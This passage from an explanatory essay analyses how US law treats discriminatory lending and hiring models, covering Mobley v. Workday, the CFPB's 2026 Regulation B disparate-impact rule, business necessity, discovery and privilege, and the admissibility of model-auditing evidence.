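People use attribution scores, probes and ablations mainly to try to show that a model relied on an attribute or something close to it, and these methods help little with the other questions. Probes are the least useful in court because they test whether a model encodes an attribute, and none of these claims depends on that.

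### When a court needs no measurements

Under rational-basis review, a state agency that refused everyone in North could win without proving anything about its model. The agency needs only a reason that officials could rationally have believed, so it would probably win even if an expert showed that postal area predicted nothing.

Measurements matter more under heightened scrutiny, because the government has to justify itself. Suppose the agency's model used applicants' sex, and the agency said this helped to predict default. The agency would need records to support that claim, and an opposing expert could test whether the model gave sex more weight than the records supported. Either side could also train a model without that feature and measure how much accuracy it lost.

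These tests concern fit, and they can't show that predicting default was the agency's actual reason.

### Reliance and intent

Similarly, a test can show that the private lender's model relies on postal area, but a claim of disparate treatment against the lender depends on why its staff built the model that way or kept using it.

A court has already relied on this difference to decide part of a case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleged that its tools discriminate against applicants who are African American, over 40 or disabled. He claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

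In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she did not give him permission to try again. But she let the disparate-impact claims proceed without requiring any evidence from inside the software. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) quotes her reasoning, which relied on the "sheer number of rejections", their timing, and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data.

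Three more plaintiffs later joined him. Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 on their expanded complaint was mostly procedural (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She allowed claims under California's employment law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She struck out one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

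The judge also let Jill Hughes pursue a disability claim based on proxies. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave and screen people out for it. An expert could test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether they show a gap for medical leave. So far the court has decided only that Hughes may make the allegation, and no ruling has established what Workday's tools rely on. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that the judge had refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination statute.

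Measurements can still be indirect evidence of intent. Suppose a lender says it uses postal area because it predicts default, but an expert removes the area and finds that the lender's losses don't change. The stated reason then looks false, and a jury may infer that the lender is hiding another one. This argument would fail against our lender, because it would lose the equivalent of 60 good customers by dropping the area, even in case 1, where repayment depends only on the group.

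### Federal agencies and disparate impact

The CFPB's rule ending disparate-impact claims under Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, quotes the new official commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that commentary, a neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it functions as a proxy and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

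An applicant therefore seems to have to prove two things. The first is that the area functions as a proxy for membership of G. An analyst can help establish this by measuring how well the area predicts membership. A lender that refused South in the mistaken belief that most of G lived there might avoid liability on this point. The second is intention, whether formed at the design stage or later. The word "applied" appears to cover a lender that included the area innocently and then kept it because it excluded G.

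Courts may overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others challenged it in a Washington court on 27 May 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. The final brief in that case is due on 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit is under way in Massachusetts. NCLC points out that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. It argues that Congress modelled ECOA on the employment law of the time, which already recognised disparate impact, and has amended the statute repeatedly without objecting to the effects test.

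That history is good evidence of what Congress expected, but the CFPB has a serious textual argument. ECOA has no phrase comparable to "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law or "otherwise unavailable" in housing law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

The Justice Department's July 2025 memo to organisations that receive federal money uses a similar test for proxies. One of its examples is recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up, so a lender that picked postal areas to include G would face the same legal risk as one that picked them to exclude it.

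On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the office's view that unequal effects should lead to liability only when they support "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". This resembles the standard the Supreme Court adopted for voting districts in *Callais* six weeks earlier.

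In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to bring claims of intentional discrimination. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* stresses that investigators can still look for a hidden motive behind a supposedly neutral policy. It also criticizes some of the measurements described earlier. It calls methods such as BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among other suspect methods.

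### Claims that survive

These changes affect which cases federal agencies bring, but they don't repeal any statute. As American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and neither a president nor an agency can remove it. *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, advice to employers from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that private plaintiffs can still sue unless the courts rule otherwise.

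| Law | What it covers | Can a claim succeed without proof of intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Government decisions | No |
| ECOA | Credit of all kinds | Not on the CFPB's reading, which two lawsuits challenge |
| Title VII | Employment | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Homes, mortgages and loans secured on a home | Yes |
| State laws | Varies | Yes in some states, including New Jersey |

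The rejected applicant's position therefore depends on what the loan was for, even if the model and the refusal are identical. A mortgage applicant can use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015). A car loan applicant would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

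Some states are moving in a different direction from the federal government. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, according to NCLC, and Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. New Jersey went furthest, adopting a detailed rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending.

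### Business necessity and less harmful alternatives

A practice with a disparate impact can still be lawful if the decision-maker has a good enough reason for it. The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many more Black applicants than white ones. Nobody had shown that either requirement predicted performance, and employees hired before the requirements were introduced did the work well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

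*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article on Mobley's case, describes how the argument now proceeds under Title VII. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that would serve the employer equally well but that the employer refused to adopt.

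Suppose our lender makes mortgages and a court applies similar steps. The lender approves 25% of G and 81.25% of everyone else. This gap is more than 15 times its standard error, so we would almost never see it by chance if area made no difference to either group. Area is the model's only feature, so the applicant can easily identify the practice responsible. This would be harder with hundreds of features, but Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process if its elements can't be separated for analysis, in which case the plaintiff wouldn't need attribution scores.

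The lender replies that refusing applicants from North saves it the equivalent of 60 good customers. This is better evidence than Duke Power had, because the saving comes from repayment records. In case 1, however, the saving exists only because the area reveals membership of G. A judge might hesitate to accept the refusals as a necessity when the lender could not lawfully refuse people openly for belonging to G.

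To answer the lender, the applicant needs an alternative model. Suppose an expert trains one on payment history instead of area. It also refuses 300 people, of whom 45 would have defaulted, so it saves the lender the same amount. But it refuses 40% of G (80 people) and 27.5% of the others (220 people), while the model that uses area refuses 75% of G and 18.75% of the others. On these figures, the lender has no reason to keep using area.

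The answer is less clear if the alternative is slightly worse. Suppose only 42 of the 300 people the alternative refuses would have defaulted. At seven customers per default, it avoids losses worth 294 customers and turns away 258 good ones, for a net gain of 36 customers instead of 60. Regulation B's old commentary asked whether less harmful means could "reasonably" achieve the lender's purpose "as well". Under that wording, a court would have to decide whether the equivalent of 24 customers is too much to give up so that 70 more members of G receive loans.

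Whether the evidence is enough also depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must produce a less discriminatory alternative. New Jersey's rule instead requires a home lender to prove that no such alternative exists, according to the complaint described by Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

A search can't fully prove that no equally profitable, less harmful model exists. Suppose the lender draws 1,000 models at random from a large pool and finds none that qualifies. It can then be 95% confident that such models make up less than 0.3% of the pool. But a pool of ten million could still contain nearly 30,000 of them, and the applicant needs only one. A reasonable court would therefore have to ask whether the lender searched diligently, not whether it ruled out every such model.

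The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey in September 2026, arguing that the safest way to comply with the state's rule is to consider race, which federal law forbids. This argument is strongest where a lender picks a model solely to raise the number of loans to G, because the CFPB's wording covers an intention to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. It is weaker where the lender drops a feature it doesn't need. The association also objects that challengers may use census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically significant. If that is accurate, a lender could have to defend itself over a gap that arose by chance. No judge had ruled on these arguments when the association sued.

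National Law Review reports that the Office of Legal Counsel also rejected the EEOC's guidelines on validation studies, which compare people's results on a test with how well they do the job. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to test for disparate impact at all. But an employer that stopped validating its tests would have little to offer a court if a private plaintiff sued. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory advises employers to keep documenting business necessity.

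### Getting hold of the evidence

Most of the methods in earlier sections require access to the model, its training data or its internal states. A plaintiff usually starts with none of these and has to ask the court to order the company to hand them over.

Mobley's lawyers asked for Workday's bias tests. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Attorney-client privilege covered the testing code and results as well as the data, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. Judge Beeler also held that Workday could not be forced to produce its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contracts, each employer owns that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

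The decision means that the people who know most about a model's behaviour may lawfully withhold their findings from rejected applicants. It doesn't stop the plaintiffs from seeking applicant data from the employers or having an expert design new tests.

Our lender could arrange its tests in the same way, but courts don't generally let a party rely on privileged results while withholding the rest of the work behind them. If the lender's lawyers kept an unfavourable test secret, the lender would have trouble using a favourable one from the same programme.

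Regulation B also gives lenders a privilege for tests of their own compliance. It applies only to tests that produce information that can't be derived from the loan files, so it might cover a paired-input test with invented applications but not a table of real refusal rates. The lender must correct any likely violation the test reveals, and it loses the privilege if it uses the results in its defence.

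### Would a judge admit it?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may give an opinion in federal court only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge can consider when assessing a scientific method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts in the field accept it. The list is flexible, and a method needn't satisfy every factor.

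Paired-input tests do well on most of these factors. The opposing expert can repeat them, and running identical inputs several times shows how much of a difference is noise. Some researchers have also measured error rates. In Arcuschin and colleagues' trial, the search missed 15% of the secret biases planted in the model, and the results are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Those rates apply to one model and to biases created by instruction, so an expert couldn't assume they hold for the lender's model.

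A court can't tell from a method's error rates alone how likely it is that a flagged model relies on a trait. Suppose a method flags 85% of the models that rely on race and 10% of those that don't. If one model in five relies on race, a flagged model is 68% likely to do so, which would meet the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If only one in ten does, the figure is 49%, just short of the standard. The expert would need other evidence about the model to justify the probability assumed before the test.

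Attribution scores would be easier to challenge, and an opposing lawyer would cite Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that two popular attribution methods often did little better than guessing. A judge could reasonably let an expert use the scores to explain the choice of features to test, but exclude them as proof that the model relied on a particular feature.

Methods that examine internal states have a shorter track record. Results like Nguyen and Tan's, which did not hold when the format changed, make it hard to state a general error rate. An expert would have to validate such a method on the lender's own model and application form.

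Experts have used estimated race in court despite its errors. The FTC cites Little v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (2017), in which an expert used BISG in a report arguing that an employment policy had a significant impact on African American candidates. That evidence concerned who was affected, not how a model worked. Researchers can also compare BISG's estimates with people's stated race and publish the errors, a direct check that few claims about a network's internal states allow.

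### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on software, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents the software's output directly. A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025.

According to its chair, the committee revised the draft rule in May 2026 but decided not to send it forward, preferring to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

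Under the revised draft, a party that offered AI output without an expert would have to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. It would ordinarily need an expert to meet them, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft wouldn't affect an auditor who testified about the lender's model, because Rule 702 already covers expert testimony. The draft could matter if a loan officer printed out a list of applicants' estimated races, or a vendor's fairness report, without understanding how the software had produced it.

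The draft note that accompanies the rule also advises courts that they should usually exclude the output of a model that nobody can explain. The party offering the output can overcome this with an expert account of the model's training and validation studies that show a low error rate. This is sensible if the dispute is about accuracy. The lender might use validation to prove that its scores predict default without explaining how the model calculates them. But a low error rate would not answer a claim of discrimination, as the pension case, Manhart, showed.

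### Reasons for a refusal

Applicants can learn something about the model without suing. Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific, principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The CFPB left this requirement unchanged in 2026. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the postal area was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment.

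The official commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons and gives two example methods. A lender can compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the lender adds income to its model and gives 20 points for living in South and none for living in North.

| | Points for area | Points for income |
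|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 0 | 28 |
| Average for all applicants | 14 | 40 |
| Average for those who only just passed | 10 | 43 |

This person lost 14 points on area and 12 on income compared with all applicants, so area ranks first. Compared with applicants who only just passed, they lost 10 on area and 15 on income, so income ranks first. A lender would probably list both factors if there were only two. But the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with hundreds of features, the choice of comparison group could determine whether area is listed at all.

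Both methods are simple attribution scores with different baselines, and they have the same limits. A notice that lists area is useful evidence that the model relied on it, but leaving area out doesn't show that the model didn't. The lender also doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against someone, so the applicant can't tell from the notice whether area matters because jobs in North are insecure or because members of G live there.

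### The lender's file on postal area

If the lender wants to keep using postal area, it should assemble its evidence before anyone sues. Regulation B requires it to keep applications for consumer loans for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue under ECOA. The lender should therefore save the exact version of the model, its training data and its test results for at least five years.

Under the CFPB's reading, the most important document is a dated record of why the lender included area as a feature. The record should name the people who proposed the feature, the evidence they had, and the other features they considered. A memo written after the first complaint would carry little weight. The other side would ask for emails and early drafts, and look for departures from the lender's usual practice. If the lender normally dropped features that improved predictions as little as area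 did, it would need to explain why it kept this one.

The file also needs repayment rates for each area within each group, because only that comparison separates case 1 from case 2, where repayment depends on the area. The lender would need records of about 2,300 past borrowers with the same make-up as its applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap in case 2. An opposing expert would first ask whether the lender had used BISG to decide who belonged to G, because that would make the comparison partly circular.

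The expert would next ask who is missing from the records, because the lender has repayment histories only for people it approved. If, for example, past loan officers approved applicants from North only when they had a guarantor, the records don't represent the 300 people who apply now. Higher interest rates in North could also have caused some of the defaults. The lender could address both points with a small trial, approving a random sample of applicants from North on the same terms as in South and recording whether they repay. Some of them would default, but no analysis of the old records could replace the trial.

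To show what the model relies on, the lender should report paired-input tests that change the area and others that change membership of G, and state what each test held fixed. If the lender reported only the membership tests, the opposing expert would switch the two groups' address patterns and show that the refusals followed the addresses.

The lender's record of the alternative models it tried would be the hardest part of its evidence to defend. The record should list every model, with its expected losses and its refusal rates in each group, and the lender should set its limit on acceptable losses before seeing the results. The opposing expert needs to find only one better model. But if that expert tried 1,000 models and reported the best, luck could explain much of that model's advantage, because the best of 1,000 independent and equally good models would look better than average by about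 three standard errors. Both sides should test their preferred models on borrowers whose data neither side used in its search.

This record can also be used against the lender. Suppose its analysts found the payment-history model, which is just as profitable and refuses 40% of G instead of 75%, and the lender kept using postal area anyway. Knowing about the harm doesn't by itself prove intent. But the lender could no longer say that it needed postal area to avoid losses, and a jury might infer that it kept postal area in order to exclude members of G.
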